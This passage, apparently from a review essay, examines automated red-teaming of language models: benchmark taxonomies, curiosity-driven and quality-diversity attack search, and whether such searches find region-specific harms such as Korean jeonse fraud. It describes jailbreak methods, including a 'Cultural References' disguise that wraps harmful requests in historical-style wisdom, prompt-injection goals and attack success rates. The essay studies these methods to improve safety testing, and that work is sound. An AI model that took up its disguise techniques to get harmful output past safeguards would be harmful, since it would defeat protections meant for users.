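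Zeng and colleagues checked how many of the 45 broader categories the older benchmarks covered. HarmBench covered 12, HEx-PHI 23 and SALAD-Bench 32. All three missed automated decisions about people, such as whether to grant a loan, even though European, American and Chinese rules all address them. The comparison supports Gaikwad's point that a list has the same limits as its sources. It also shows that researchers can find many of the missing categories by reading more documents, without running a field study in each country.

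More categories do not always make a better test, however, because categories taken from laws reflect what governments want to prevent, which is not always what harms the people they govern. The taxonomy's paper calls it censorship when Chinese regulators try to make companies avoid risks such as "undermining national unity". AIR-Bench, the test set built from the taxonomy, gives a model full marks for refusing a request. A model that refuses to help write a peaceful argument for a region's independence could therefore score as safe, even though the person asking might see the refusal as the harm.

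The taxonomy's 314 categories also represent fewer than 314 separate ideas. Of these categories, 72 pair a kind of privacy violation with a kind of data, and 60 pair a kind of discrimination with a protected characteristic. Together they make up 42% of the total. Such pairs are still useful for checking that a model treats caste as seriously as race.

The choice of jurisdictions has a similar limit. The creators chose the European Union, the United States and China partly because most leading AI companies and products come from there. That makes sense for a study of AI regulation, but the list reflects where companies build AI systems more closely than where people use them. The sources included no Korean, Indian or Nigerian regulations. Jeonse fraud would still fit under the taxonomy's fraud headings, but a tester would have to think of it.

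### From 314 categories to test prompts

A harm category doesn't specify a setting, so the prompts written for it supply one. For AIR-Bench, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus draft prompts for each category, which people edited, typically in two or three rounds. They repeated this until each category had five to ten good prompts. They then added versions in uncommon dialects and versions that appealed to expert authority, which brought the total to 5,694 prompts.

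In their worked example, the model has to decide whether a client named John Doe, who has a credit score of 720, qualifies for a $50,000 personal loan. To vary the category, the researchers suggest mortgages, small business loans and personal credit lines, none of which requires a different country's banking rules. Dialect versions also change how a request sounds without necessarily changing its setting. Other prompts in the collection may have local settings, since people reviewed them all, but the procedure does not require any.

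*AutoRedTeamer* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025) automated this step. Its system starts from the names of the 314 categories. One component breaks a category into more specific risks and scenarios, and another writes test prompts for them. A third chooses ways to disguise each prompt, using a record of which disguises have worked before. If a prompt keeps failing or drifts away from its category, the system rewrites or replaces it.

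The resulting prompts succeeded more often than AIR-Bench's in 43 of the 45 broader categories. Against one version of Meta's Llama 3, the attack success rate rose from 21% to 90%. This is good evidence that an attacker can work through a long list without a person writing a prompt for every entry. The extra successes may not include any harms missing from AIR-Bench, though, because repeatedly disguising and rewriting prompts can raise the success rate for the same harms.

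Zhou and colleagues also report that their prompts were nearly as diverse as human-written ones. Their evidence is a plot of embeddings of successful prompts from three randomly chosen broader categories, where their prompts spread about as widely as AIR-Bench's. But models had drafted the AIR-Bench prompts before people edited them, so the comparison was partly between two sets of model-written text. If both sets favoured American settings, they could overlap closely on the plot even though both had few prompts set elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that the biases of the underlying models limit the diversity of the tests.

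Zhou and colleagues describe the prompt-writing component as varying the people it targets, including "different regions, cultures, or communities". But its printed instructions call for diverse settings and targets without mentioning regions or cultures. The component may still have produced some local prompts, because an earlier step analyses the category and passes on its results. Zhou and colleagues do not report how many prompts depended on knowledge of a particular place.

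One of the system's disguises adds cultural variety without changing the harm being tested. A language model proposed this attack, called "Cultural References", and wrote the code for it, including a list of 12 "cultural regions". All of them are past eras or civilisations, such as Ancient Mesopotamia, Feudal Japan, Pre-colonial Africa and Viking Age Scandinavia. The code picks a region and a literary style, generates some traditional-sounding wisdom, and wraps the original harmful request in it. The attack succeeded 48% of the time against Llama 3.1 70B, so it was useful for finding weaknesses. But a request for bomb instructions in the style of a Mesopotamian text still tests the same known harm, and the list adds no harms specific to any present-day country.

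A long category list can also leave most combinations of harm and place untested. If an attacker writes ten prompts for each of the 314 categories and sets 1% of them in Korea, about 31 of the 3,140 prompts will be Korean, and a given category, such as fraud, has only about a 10% chance of including at least one. Even if there is a Korean fraud prompt, it might be about phishing. Telling the attacker to write ten fraud prompts set in Korea would help far more than adding another hundred categories. Someone who knows Korean housing would still have to read the prompts to see whether any involved jeonse fraud.

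### The research literature and the people who produce it

Attackers also inherit methods and examples from published research, most of which deals only with English. Yong and colleagues collected nearly 300 papers from 2020 to 2024 whose abstracts contained "safe" or "safety", all from conferences and workshops of the Association for Computational Linguistics, the main professional body for research on language technology. They read the papers and removed 28% as irrelevant. Their yearly counts for the rest add up to 169 papers that studied only English and 49 that studied another language or several languages.

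| Year | English only | Other or several languages | Share English only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Yong and colleagues describe the gap as growing, and measured in number of papers it did grow, from 5 in 2020 to 83 in 2024. But the English-only share shows no clear rise, and the early percentages are based on very few papers. English appeared nearly ten times as often as Chinese, the second most studied language. Jailbreaking, which means getting around a model's safety training, was among the topics with the largest imbalance. Of the English-only papers, 50.6% never named the language they studied, while every paper on other languages did. A developer who borrows prompts from one of those English-only papers may get no warning that the prompts were tested only in English.

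The sample probably misses some work, so the wider field could be more or less skewed than the counts suggest. It could be more skewed because Yong and colleagues chose these conferences as ones they considered more linguistically diverse than the main machine-learning conferences. It could be less skewed because studies of hate speech in other languages may not use the word "safety" in their abstracts. The counts also cover languages, not local harms. Afrikaans, for example, appeared in a single paper that covered about 30 languages, which leaves little room to study harms specific to South Africa.

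The interviews by Alvarado Garcia and colleagues suggest that Western authorship is not the whole problem. Half of the 22 participants were in Asia, including three each in South Korea and Singapore, while nine were in the United States and two in Europe. All had backgrounds in computer science, and none reported working on red-teaming with experts from other fields. A few had worked with such experts on other projects, including one who had worked with biologists on drug discovery.

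That shared training seems to affect which questions researchers ask. Twenty participants described red-teaming as a search through a vast space of possible prompts, so they focused on success rates, coverage and efficiency. Several still recognised that harm depends on context. A participant in South Korea pointed out that a response can be acceptable in English but sound odd in Korean. Another said that social scientists would be more sensitive to some ideas than computer scientists.

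The sample does not represent company red teams. The researchers invited 76 people, starting with those whose datasets and papers were most prominent, and 22 agreed to be interviewed. Fifteen were PhD students and only three worked in industry. Large AI companies may employ lawyers, doctors or regional specialists whom these interviews would miss. The findings are more informative about the public datasets that other researchers download and reuse.

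One participant, a foreign researcher in South Korea, could not decide whether prompts about smoking cannabis were harmful, because the law there differed from the law in his home country. A Korean lawyer could have helped by explaining Korean law, but the researcher would still have had to decide which country's law the test should apply.

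## Curiosity-driven search and what it counts as new

Curiosity-driven search trains an attacker model by rewarding unfamiliar prompts, so an attacker that starts from English seed prompts could still reach harms its developers never thought of. Whether it would find a harm such as jeonse fraud depends on how the method measures novelty and whether the attacker ever writes about that harm.

### Why a successful attacker repeats itself

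Ordinary reinforcement learning gives the hundredth copy of a successful prompt the same reward as the first. Once an attacker finds a few prompts that work, training makes it more likely to write them again, which reinforces them further. Prompts it has not tried get no reward, even if they would work equally well.

Tava (2026) followed this process round by round in *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*. The attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful goals, and a judge scored each attack 1 for success or 0 for failure. Training compared each score with the average for its group of 16. If one attack succeeds and 15 fail, the success gets a training weight of nearly +4 and each failure gets about −0.25. If all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the attacker learns nothing from that group.

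After 24 rounds, attacks on the same goal were about half as far apart in embedding distance as before training, and more than 80% of the attacks in the main run began with the same four words. From the first round onwards, the successful attacks were more alike than the full set the attacker had written, so each round of training favoured a narrower group. This happened whether the target stayed fixed or learned to refuse earlier attacks. Tava ran each version only once, with one judge, and does not claim to have found a single cause.

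### The objective, term by term

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-driven Red-teaming for Large Language Models*, changed what the attacker earns. In simplified notation, their attacker learns to maximise the average value of

judge's reward − β × drift + λ₁ × randomness + λ₂ × novelty of wording + λ₃ × novelty of meaning

where β and the λs are weights that the researchers choose.

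The judge's reward is a hate-speech classifier's estimate of the probability that the target's response is toxic, so calm, polite instructions for defrauding a tenant would probably receive a very low reward.

Drift is movement away from the starting model's word probabilities. Perez and colleagues also penalised it, which keeps the prompts close to natural language. Hong and colleagues set the penalty's weight, β, at 0.001. They found that a larger penalty made the prompts more varied but less successful, because the attacker stayed close to a starting model that attacked poorly.

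The randomness term, called an entropy bonus, rewards the attacker for keeping many outputs possible. It does not depend on earlier prompts, so an attacker can earn it by drawing repeatedly from the same large set of prompts. On its own, the bonus increased variety only slightly.

The two novelty terms compare each new prompt with earlier ones. One measures how many short runs of words the new prompt shares with everything the attacker has written during training. The other converts prompts into embeddings and measures how close the new one is to the earlier ones. Both reduce the reward for similar prompts, so a prompt that once scored well scores lower as the attacker repeats it. Each term has a weight of 1, the same as the judge's reward.

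Because the terms are added together, a failed attack can still receive some reward for being new. This can encourage exploration but also nonsense, so Hong and colleagues penalised gibberish in their chatbot experiments. The published examples for the detector they used include "22 madhur old punjab pickle chennai" and "Madhur study in a teacher". Both are garbled, so they do not show that the detector penalises sensible prompts about India. But a filter could penalise such prompts if its training examples linked unfamiliar names with nonsense, and this would counteract the novelty terms.

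### Early results

The attacker in the 2024 experiments was GPT-2, which has 137 million parameters and was very small even then. In one task it received the first four words of a film review and added a few more, and the target continued the text. In another it received three ordinary instructions from a public dataset and wrote a fourth for a chatbot. The attacker had no list of harms, so what counted as harmful depended entirely on the classifier. Adding the novelty terms made the prompts more varied in both tasks. It also made them more successful in the chatbot task and no less successful in the film-review task.

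Hong and colleagues printed nine prompts from ordinary reinforcement learning and nine from the curiosity-driven attacker, all used against the chatbot Dolly. Seven of the nine from ordinary reinforcement learning asked for the difference between a man and "a black". The curiosity-driven attacker's nine were all different, although five were about sex. One of the ordinary attacker's prompts asked about "wetback", an American slur for Mexican migrants, and the chatbot's answer mentioned Texas. An attacker can therefore find a local harm without anyone naming a place, at least in the case of the United States, but nine selected examples cannot show how often this happens.

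The best-known result came from attacking a version of LLaMA 2 that Meta had trained to avoid toxic answers. The model had scored 0% on an existing toxicity test, but the curiosity-driven attacker found 196 prompts whose responses the classifier marked as toxic. Sixteen people who each tried for five minutes found none.

But some of those 196 successes may be the judge's mistakes. When asked about its best time playing college football, the model replied that college football was not a real activity, and the classifier put the probability of toxicity at 51%. It gave 88% to a polite reply that a question about a Chinese cook made no sense. These answers are strange, but they hardly seem toxic. Rewarding novelty can lead an attacker to find more of a judge's errors as well as more of a target's failures.

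### How far training can raise a rare prompt

Without the randomness and novelty terms, the best possible attacker under a drift penalty follows a simple formula, which Yun, St-Charles and colleagues (2025), in *Active Attacks*, give in their account of earlier methods:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

Suppose the attacker starts with a one-in-a-million chance of writing a prompt about jeonse fraud, every such prompt earns a reward of 1, and β is 0.1. The reward multiplies the weight of these prompts by exp(1/0.1), or about 22,000, which raises it to 0.022. If no other prompt earns anything, the rest keep a weight of about 1, and the share of jeonse prompts rises to 0.022 ÷ 1.022, or about 2%, which a tester would easily notice.

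In practice, other prompts also earn rewards. If 1% of the attacker's original output also earns a reward of 1, the jeonse share reaches only about 0.01%. The best possible attacker keeps the original ratio between the probabilities of any two prompts with the same reward. If the original attacker was a thousand times as likely to write about American mortgage fraud as about jeonse, and both earn the same reward, the best possible attacker is also a thousand times as likely to do so, whatever the value of β.

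The formula also describes only the endpoint of training, which an actual run may not reach. If one in a million of the attacker's samples is a jeonse prompt, then 100,000 samples, the number Hong and colleagues generated in their film-review task, have only about a 10% chance of including one for training to reinforce. If the judge gives jeonse prompts no reward, the multiplier is exp(0), or 1, and their share never rises, however many samples the attacker generates.

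A novelty bonus adds to the reward inside the exponential, so it can offset the ratio of two equally successful prompts' original probabilities. With β at 0.1, a jeonse prompt would need a bonus about 0.7 higher than a mortgage prompt's to cancel a thousandfold disadvantage. With β at 0.001, as in the experiments by Hong and colleagues, a difference of about 0.007 would be enough. These figures are approximate because the bonus changes as the attacker writes, but they suggest that a weak drift penalty is less of an obstacle than getting the first example.

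The bonus cannot reward a prompt that the attacker has not written, but it might lead the attacker there in steps. The attacker might write one prompt that mentions Korea, earn a bonus for it, write more about Korea, move on to Korean housing and eventually describe a deposit fraud. Since the novelty bonus is added to the reward for a successful attack, each step could be rewarded even if the attack failed. This is the best argument that curiosity can overcome a prior, but it depends on the attacker taking that route rather than one of many others. Even then, if the judge doesn't recognise the harm, a jeonse prompt earns only its novelty bonus, which shrinks with repetition, and a tester who reads only the successful attacks never sees it.

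### Choosing the goals before the attacks

*Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* (Beutel, Xiao and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) separates choosing what to attack from finding an attack that works. In the first stage, a language model writes a large set of goals, each with a yes-or-no question for checking whether the target's response meets it. The second stage trains an attacker to pursue those goals. The attacker makes several attempts at each goal and gets a higher reward when an attempt differs in style from the most similar earlier one.

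To measure style, the researchers remove the part of each embedding that the goals account for. Switching from a satirical article to a role-play therefore earns a reward, while changing the subject is meant to earn little. They also multiply the parts of the reward instead of adding them, so a failed attack earns almost nothing, however original it is. This method would therefore not reward the gradual route from Korea to Korean housing to deposit fraud.

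In this design, the choice of topic depends less on the attacker's prior and more on the source of the goals. Beutel and colleagues used two sources. Their first task was prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or other material that a model reads. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a few example goals, such as making the model say that the user has won a car, and asked for 200 more that were "all quite diverse". The printed requests do not ask for variety across countries, so GPT-4 Turbo's prior determined how much the goals varied.

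For unsafe requests, a model turned conversations that human red-teamers had written for an Anthropic dataset into 5,000 training goals. The examples printed with its instructions include explaining how to embezzle money and giving the home address of Elizabeth Warren, a US senator. The prior here came mostly from the red-teamers, and curiosity did not choose the goals in either task.

This arrangement makes the goals easy to change. A tester could ask the first model for 200 frauds that depend on Korean law, have a Korean lawyer check them, and leave the second stage as it is. But the results for unsafe requests suggest that supplying a goal may not be enough.

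| Training method | Variety of attacks | Success by general classifier | Success by the goal's own question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.02 | 96% | 0% |
| Curiosity-driven | 0.08 | 69% | 1% |
| Generated goals, single attempt | 0.11 | 89% | 15% |
| Generated goals, several attempts, style reward | 0.14 | 79% | 3% |

Variety here is measured using embeddings, with higher scores meaning more varied attacks. An untrained attacker given one example had the highest variety score, 0.24, but only 1% of its attacks succeeded. Results differed widely between runs, especially for the curiosity-driven attacker, whose success rate had a margin of ±42 percentage points.

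The last column matters most for local harms. The attackers trained on goals were rewarded with the average of two scores, one from the goal's own question and one from OpenAI's general moderation classifier. They mostly learned to trigger the classifier and largely ignored the goals. An attacker told to elicit help with jeonse fraud might return a successful attack about something else. In the prompt-injection task, where the goal's question alone determined success, the trained attackers met between 32% and 42% of their goals. A tester with a list of local harms would probably do better to reward attackers only for eliciting those harms, provided the judge can recognise them.

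### Successors

According to *DiveR-CT* (2024), novelty rewards based on the meaning of earlier prompts encourage variety at first but become less effective as training continues. The formula used by Hong and colleagues suggests one possible reason. It compares a new prompt with all the earlier ones together, so an exact copy of one prompt among 40,000 loses little reward if it differs from the rest. Beutel and colleagues avoid this by comparing each attempt with the closest earlier one.

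Another group of methods trains the attacker to write prompts with probability proportional to their reward, instead of concentrating on those with the highest reward. The attacker therefore keeps producing moderately successful attacks alongside the best ones. These attackers are called generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, and *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) is a recent version. *DiveR-CT* objects that this training gives the attacker no incentive to look for new kinds of successful attack. In the version that Yun and colleagues describe, the target distribution also includes the starting model's probabilities, so that model's prior still influences which prompts the attacker writes.

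Yun and colleagues changed the target as well. Their method, Active Attacks, collects an attacker's successful prompts, trains the target to refuse them, and starts again with a fresh attacker. Prompts that worked in one round should stop earning rewards in the next. When they hardened a target against an ordinary GFlowNet's attacks, about 31% of Active Attacks' prompts still succeeded. When they hardened it against Active Attacks instead, 0.07% of the GFlowNet's prompts did. The extra training added about 6% to the running time.

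In the jeonse example, this would help if the target learned to refuse the other prompts that earn a reward. The share that jeonse prompts could reach would then move back towards 2%. Each fresh attacker provides another chance to find the rare harm, but it still starts with a one-in-a-million chance of mentioning jeonse, and the judge stays the same throughout.

Recent work on prompt injection has also encountered the limits of measuring novelty by text. In *PIPETTE*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that attackers rewarded for novel text can earn the reward by rewording a single strategy, and propose rewarding new strategies instead. *AutoPI* (2026) describes Google's red-teaming of Gemini 4 as rewarding novel manipulation techniques, but publishes no figures on the range of techniques covered.

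### What embedding distance measures

Experiments give some reason to doubt that a novelty reward leaves curiosity-driven search free to go anywhere, even though the reward contains no list of Western harms. Yun and colleagues trained an attacker with a reward for embedding distance, and it scored relatively well on that measure. Yet the examples they printed from it were all about weaknesses in computer networks, several about denial-of-service attacks, which overload a system until it stops working. Beutel and colleagues similarly found that attacks from their curiosity-driven baseline looked "fairly uniform to the human eye" despite seemingly high scores for variety.

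Different measures can also give different results for the same prompts. In Tava's experiment, embedding distance fell by about half in two of the three versions, while a measure based on shared three-word sequences barely changed. Rewarding an attacker for new three-word sequences would therefore have done little to make it change its prompts.

The bonus also depends on the embedding model's own training data. If that data contains little about Korean housing, the model might place jeonse fraud close to American rental fraud, which would make the bonus small, or place the unfamiliar word far from everything else, which would make it large. The embedding model in Tava's experiment was built for English, so its treatment of Korean terms is especially uncertain. A tester could check this in advance by comparing the distance between frauds that rely on different laws with the distance between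 frauds that differ only in wording. If the second distance is larger, the reward would favour rewording over new local harms.

Even with an ideal measure of distance, the novelty bonus would not favor one kind of new prompt over another. After a thousand prompts about American mortgage fraud, a prompt about Korea's jeonse leases would be new, but so would one about stealing a submarine. The bonus would reward both, and the attacker's prior would still influence which it tries first.

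A prompt that names a new country may still test a known harm. One attack that Yun and colleagues found is a question about whether it is wrong to be prejudiced against people from Brazil, and it would work with almost any country in place of Brazil.

### An experiment that would show escape

To show that curiosity-driven search escapes its base model's prior, researchers would have to count the local harms it finds rather than measure distances between prompts. They could train two attackers from the same base model against the same target, one with a novelty reward and one without, then sample the same number of prompts from each attacker and from the base model. No instruction or seed prompt would name a place. Before training, people from several countries would list local harms, and the researchers would keep those lists out of the training data. The people who wrote the lists would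 later read samples of the prompts and responses, including those the judge had marked as failed attacks, and add any harms they had missed.

The judge used in training would have to recognise the local harms, because otherwise a poor result could be caused by the judge rather than the search. The experiment would also need several runs, because results vary so much, and enough prompts to catch rare harms.

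The attacker with the novelty reward would count as escaping its cultural blind spots if it found more distinct local harms than both the ordinary attacker and the untrained model. Another attacker, told only the names of the countries, would show how much a simple instruction achieves. If that attacker found jeonse fraud quickly and the curiosity-driven one did not, the result would support the weak claim that attackers rarely reach local harms unless someone tells them to.

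The published experiments by Hong, Beutel, Yun and their colleagues measured other things. Yun and colleagues came closest, because they counted harm categories as well as distances, and their attacker found successful prompts in 6 of 11 categories. But the categories were those built into the judge, a classifier made by Meta. It classifies a question about faking an injury for insurance money under non-violent crimes, and jeonse fraud would presumably fall under the same category. If so, an attacker that had already found any other fraud would not increase its category count by discovering jeonse fraud.

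## Quality-diversity search and who chooses its dimensions

With a novelty reward, a distance measure determines what counts as different. In quality-diversity search, people usually decide this beforehand by choosing which features should vary. The search keeps only the best solution for each combination of those features. This stops an attacker from filling its results with one successful prompt, but it also means that differences in other features don't count as diversity.

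### How MAP-Elites fills a grid

Most quality-diversity red-teaming builds on MAP-Elites, an algorithm that Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (2015). Suppose an engineer wants designs for walking robots and cares most about speed. Ordinary optimisation would look for the single fastest design. MAP-Elites can look for the fastest design at each height and weight:

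1. Divide height and weight into intervals. Each pair of intervals is a cell in a grid, called the archive.
2. Generate some random designs, measure them, and put each in the cell that matches its height and weight.
3. Pick a stored design at random and change it slightly.
4. Measure the new design's speed, height and weight.
5. Store it if its cell is empty or if it is faster than the design already there. Otherwise discard it.
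6. Repeat from step 3.

For each cell z, the algorithm looks for the solution x that maximises f(x), subject to d(x) = z, where f measures quality and d gives the chosen features. Two solutions with the same d compete for the same cell, however much they differ in other ways. If d includes a robot's size but not its number of legs, a four-legged robot and a six-legged one of the same size compete, so the finished archive may contain no six-legged robots.

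A full archive can also hold solutions that have a lot in common. Vassiliades and Mouret (2018) argued in *Discovering the Elite Hypervolume by Leveraging Interspecies Correlation* that the best solutions from different cells are likely to lie close together in the space of possible designs, even when their behaviour varies widely.

### Rainbow Teaming

Samvelyan, Raparthy and colleagues (2024), from Meta, University College London and the University of Oxford, were the first to apply quality-diversity search to attacks on language models, in *Rainbow Teaming*. Their archive stores prompts in a grid of 100 cells, with ten risk categories, such as criminal planning and self-harm, on one axis and ten attack styles, such as role play and misspellings, on the other.

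In each round, a script picks a stored prompt at random and separately picks a cell for the next prompt. It might take a role-play prompt about criminal planning and aim for a misspelled prompt about fraud. A language model called the mutator rewrites the prompt once to change the risk category and again to change the style. The script discards rewrites that share too much wording with the original, which removed about 24% of them. The target answers the new prompt, and a judge model compares its answer with the one given to the prompt already in the cell. The judge votes several times, with the order of the answers swapped, and the prompt that drew the more unsafe answer stays in the archive.

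MAP-Elites measures a solution to find its cell, but in Rainbow Teaming the script chooses the cell first. Samvelyan and colleagues did this partly because the mutator could neglect entire categories if left to itself. Choosing the cell first offsets the mutator's prior, but only between the categories on the axes. Within the fraud cells, the prior still influences which frauds the mutator writes about.

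After 2,000 rounds, GPT-4 judged about 92% of the archive's prompts successful against small versions of Llama 2 and Llama 3, and 98% against Mistral 7B and Vicuna 7B. These figures cover only the prompts that survived, so they measure the share of cells that held a working attack, not the success rate of all attempts. Moving prompts between cells worked better than writing every prompt from scratch or rewriting prompts only within their own cells.

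Without the filter on wording, the success rate rose to 99%, but the prompts became much more alike because the mutator reused effective prompts in several cells. This fits Vassiliades and Mouret's argument and means 100 full cells can contain far fewer than 100 separate ideas.

The count of successes also depended heavily on the judge. In a test on 100 specified harmful behaviours, one classifier marked 66 prompts as successful, covering 41 behaviours, and another marked 8, covering 7. In a cybersecurity test, the automated judges marked every stored prompt as successful against four target models, while human experts put the success rate at 80% to 94%.

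Archives can also supply training data. Samvelyan and colleagues trained a Llama 2 model to refuse the prompts from 12 archives, and the attack success rate on three held-out archives fell from 92% to 0.3%. A new search against the retrained model still reached a 39% success rate. All of these archives had the same axes, so the improvement is little evidence that the model also resists harms that the axes do not separate.

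Samvelyan and colleagues list the fixed, predefined features as a limitation and suggest discovering them automatically in future work. They add that the method is unlikely to produce a prompt for one specific behaviour, such as writing a fake news article about a particular public figure. Jeonse fraud is a similarly specific behaviour.

### Later archives with the same categories

The approach spread quickly. Google's *Gemini 2.5* report (2025) cites Samvelyan and colleagues when describing automated red-teaming. *T-MAP* (2026) applies MAP-Elites to AI agents, counting an attack as successful if it leads the agent to carry out a harmful sequence of actions with its software tools. The attacks in its archive still vary along "chosen dimensions".

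Wang, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming*, moved the archive into the training of attacker models, as an alternative to novelty rewards based on wording or embeddings. Their grid has 14 risk categories and 11 styles, or 154 cells. Four attackers, all based on the small model GPT-2, divide the styles between them. At each training step, an attacker receives a category and a style, and its reward is

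P(response is unsafe) × P(response fits the category) × P(prompt fits the style).

Llama Guard, a safety classifier made by Meta, estimates the first two probabilities, and a general-purpose language model estimates the third. Because the terms are multiplied, a harm that Llama Guard rates as likely unsafe but cannot confidently place in a category gets a low reward. If it gives jeonse fraud a 0.9 probability of being unsafe but only a 0.3 probability of being a non-violent crime, the reward cannot exceed 0.27.

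Wang and colleagues report 27.63% better coverage than earlier methods, where coverage is the share of the 154 cells that contain a prompt. This is good evidence that their attackers fill a given grid more completely, but it doesn't show how well they find different harms that share a cell. The method keeps several prompts per cell for training, so an unusual one can remain there for a while, but the evaluation counts only the most toxic prompt in each cell.

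The 14 categories come from Llama Guard, and Rainbow Teaming's list expanded an earlier version of them. Llama Guard therefore supplied categories for the axis and scored the results. A harm that its developers overlooked could be missing from both the categories and the scoring, and a perfect coverage score would not reveal the omission.

The wording of a category matters. Llama Guard's "Specialized Advice" category, for example, includes any response with specialised financial, medical or legal advice. It would cover the reassuring answer to a tenant with a fraudulent lease, which falls outside a list of malicious requests, but also an accurate warning about the same lease. An attacker could fill the cell with harmless legal advice, and a tester who looked only at coverage would not know whether the target had misled anyone.

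### Two insults in one cell

Llama Guard defines hate as demeaning people because of characteristics such as race and caste. Suppose an archive with ten harm categories and ten attack styles has a cell for hateful role play, which already holds a prompt that drew a racist insult from the target. The mutator then writes a prompt that draws an insult based on caste, perhaps using a family name that a reader outside India would think neutral. The cell can hold only one prompt. If the judge scores the racist answer as worse, the archive discards the caste prompt and keeps no record that the target produced the caste-based insult.

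Either prompt could still be kept under another style, since the archive has ten cells for hate. The likelihood depends on the mutator, the target and the judge. Suppose 1% of the mutator's hateful prompts concern caste, and the judge's choices don't depend on whether a prompt does. Each cell then has a 1% chance of ending up with a caste prompt, and there is about a 10% chance that at least one of the ten does.

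Competition can also favour prompts about local harms. The target may have learned to refuse racist requests but not requests about caste. If the mutator has a 1% chance of writing a caste prompt on each of 200 tries, and such a prompt always wins, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. The archive tends to keep whatever the target handles worst, provided the judge can recognise the harm. A judge that treated a surname associated with caste as an ordinary family name would reject every caste prompt.

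Rainbow Teaming also directs fewer attempts to cells that already hold a strong attack. This is efficient if each cell represents one harm, but if a cell covers several, an early success with a racist prompt leaves fewer chances to find a prompt about caste.

All 100 cells can therefore be full, with a 100% attack success rate, even if no prompt covers a local harm. For example, one phishing prompt is enough to fill a fraud cell that could have held a prompt about jeonse fraud.

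### Adding an axis for place

An obvious remedy is to add an axis of 20 places, which turns 100 cells into 2,000. A racist prompt about the United States and a prompt about caste in India then no longer compete for the same cell. If the archive has no prompts about hate in India, a tester can see the empty cells and direct the attacker there.

But people chose the axis and its 20 places, so the grid can't reveal gaps in testing for any other country. The larger grid also needs more computing time. A search with 2,000 attempts averages 20 per cell on a 100-cell grid, but would average only one per cell on the larger grid. A tester could save attempts by dropping the style axis and keeping the 10 risk categories and 20 places, which make 200 cells. Wang and colleagues note that an attack style usually transfers easily from one risk category to another, so the tester could add styles later.

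Filling the cells accurately is harder than naming them. Rainbow Teaming adapts stored prompts, so it could turn a prompt about phishing in Chicago into one about phishing in Seoul. The new prompt would be culturally adapted and would fill the cell for fraud in Korea without testing a local harm. To produce a prompt about jeonse instead, the mutator would have to depart from the prompt it was rewriting.

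*AART* (Radharapu, Robinson and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier procedure at Google for generating test prompts for a particular product, in which testers specify regions directly. Developers choose the dimensions that matter, a language model lists values for each, and developers can edit the lists. The model then writes prompts for combinations of the values. The procedure has no archive or repeated search.

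In the demonstration, the product was an English-language writing tool with users around the world, and the dimensions were dangerous activities, kinds of text and regions. The researchers asked Google's PaLM model for the regions and subregions defined by the United Nations and used its answer unedited. The list had 26 entries, some overlapping. Canada, Mexico and the United States each had an entry, while Korea, India and Nigeria were covered only by entries such as "eastern asia", "south-central asia" and "sub-saharan africa". People chose region as a dimension, but PaLM's answer determined which places were listed separately.

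Naming regions in AART's instructions had a large effect on its prompts. Region names appeared in 41.0% of AART's 3,269 prompts, compared with 0% (rounded) of 3,899 prompts from a method adapted from Perez and colleagues. The difference is partly built in, since AART was given the region names and a prompt that mentioned Florence but not Europe would not count. The researchers read 120 of AART's prompts and found that 96.7% referred to the intended region. Coverage was uneven, with five names (Mexico, Europe, Africa, Asia and Micronesia) making up 53.4% of the region mentions.

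AART's instructions also called for local slang, proper nouns and topics unique to the region. Some of the published prompts move a familiar harm to a new setting, like a request for a social media post on how to graffiti the statue of David in Florence. Others depend more on the place, such as a request for a guide to loopholes in Chile's tax code for gambling winnings. A judge would need to know Chilean law to tell whether an answer described evasion, a legal deduction or something invented. Another prompt is about how to make ayahuasca in the Amazon, which is a crime in some places but not others.

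Radharapu and colleagues did not have people from each region check the prompts. They warn that model-written data may contain bias and factual errors, particularly on complex social and cultural subjects, and that covering these subjects still requires human expertise. AART is therefore good evidence that an instruction can get an attacker to mention places when it otherwise tends not to, but weak evidence that the attacker then writes about the harms that matter there.

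### A Polish version of the grid

In *Rainbow-Teaming for the Polish Language*, Krasnodębska, Chrabąszcz and Kusa (2025) kept the 14 categories from Llama Guard and ten attack styles inspired by Rainbow Teaming, but rebuilt the level below them for Polish. They did not translate English test prompts or add an axis for place.

Language models drafted specific activities for each category and ways to carry out each style. The team reviewed the drafts by hand, with a Polish speaker checking the activities. The final set has 278 activities and 124 style descriptions. Some of the styles, such as Polish prison slang and the Kashubian dialect, are ones a translation would not have produced. The published activities are more general and include murder, plagiarism, antisemitism and election manipulation. None of them depends on Polish law or history the way jeonse fraud depends on Korean leases.

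A script then picked a category, an activity and a style at random, and Bielik, a model built for Polish, wrote the prompt. The team had also tried Mistral's Mixtral models, but they wrote weaker Polish and could not handle its dialects and wordplay. Llama Guard removed any supposedly harmful prompt it classified as safe, leaving 18,656 harmful prompts. The team also made 9,724 harmless ones to check whether models refused too often.

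The paper is presented as a reproducibility study, and Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026), in *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, describe it as a replication or extension of Rainbow Teaming. But its procedure has no archive, rewriting of earlier prompts or competition for cells, so it tests Rainbow Teaming's grid and not its search. The lack of competition has one advantage for local harms, because a racist prompt cannot displace one about caste. The 278 activities have about 67 prompts each on average. If the reviewer had added a fraud specific to Polish housing, it would probably have had dozens of prompts too, provided they passed the filter.

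| Target model | Attack success rate | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Bielik 7B | 63.8% | 0.5% |
| Bielik 11B | 45.3% | 0.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 31.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 22.3% | 0.4% |
| Mistral Nemo | 21.9% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.7% | 0.9% |
| PLLuM (four models) | 0.6–1.0% | 5.3–9.2% |

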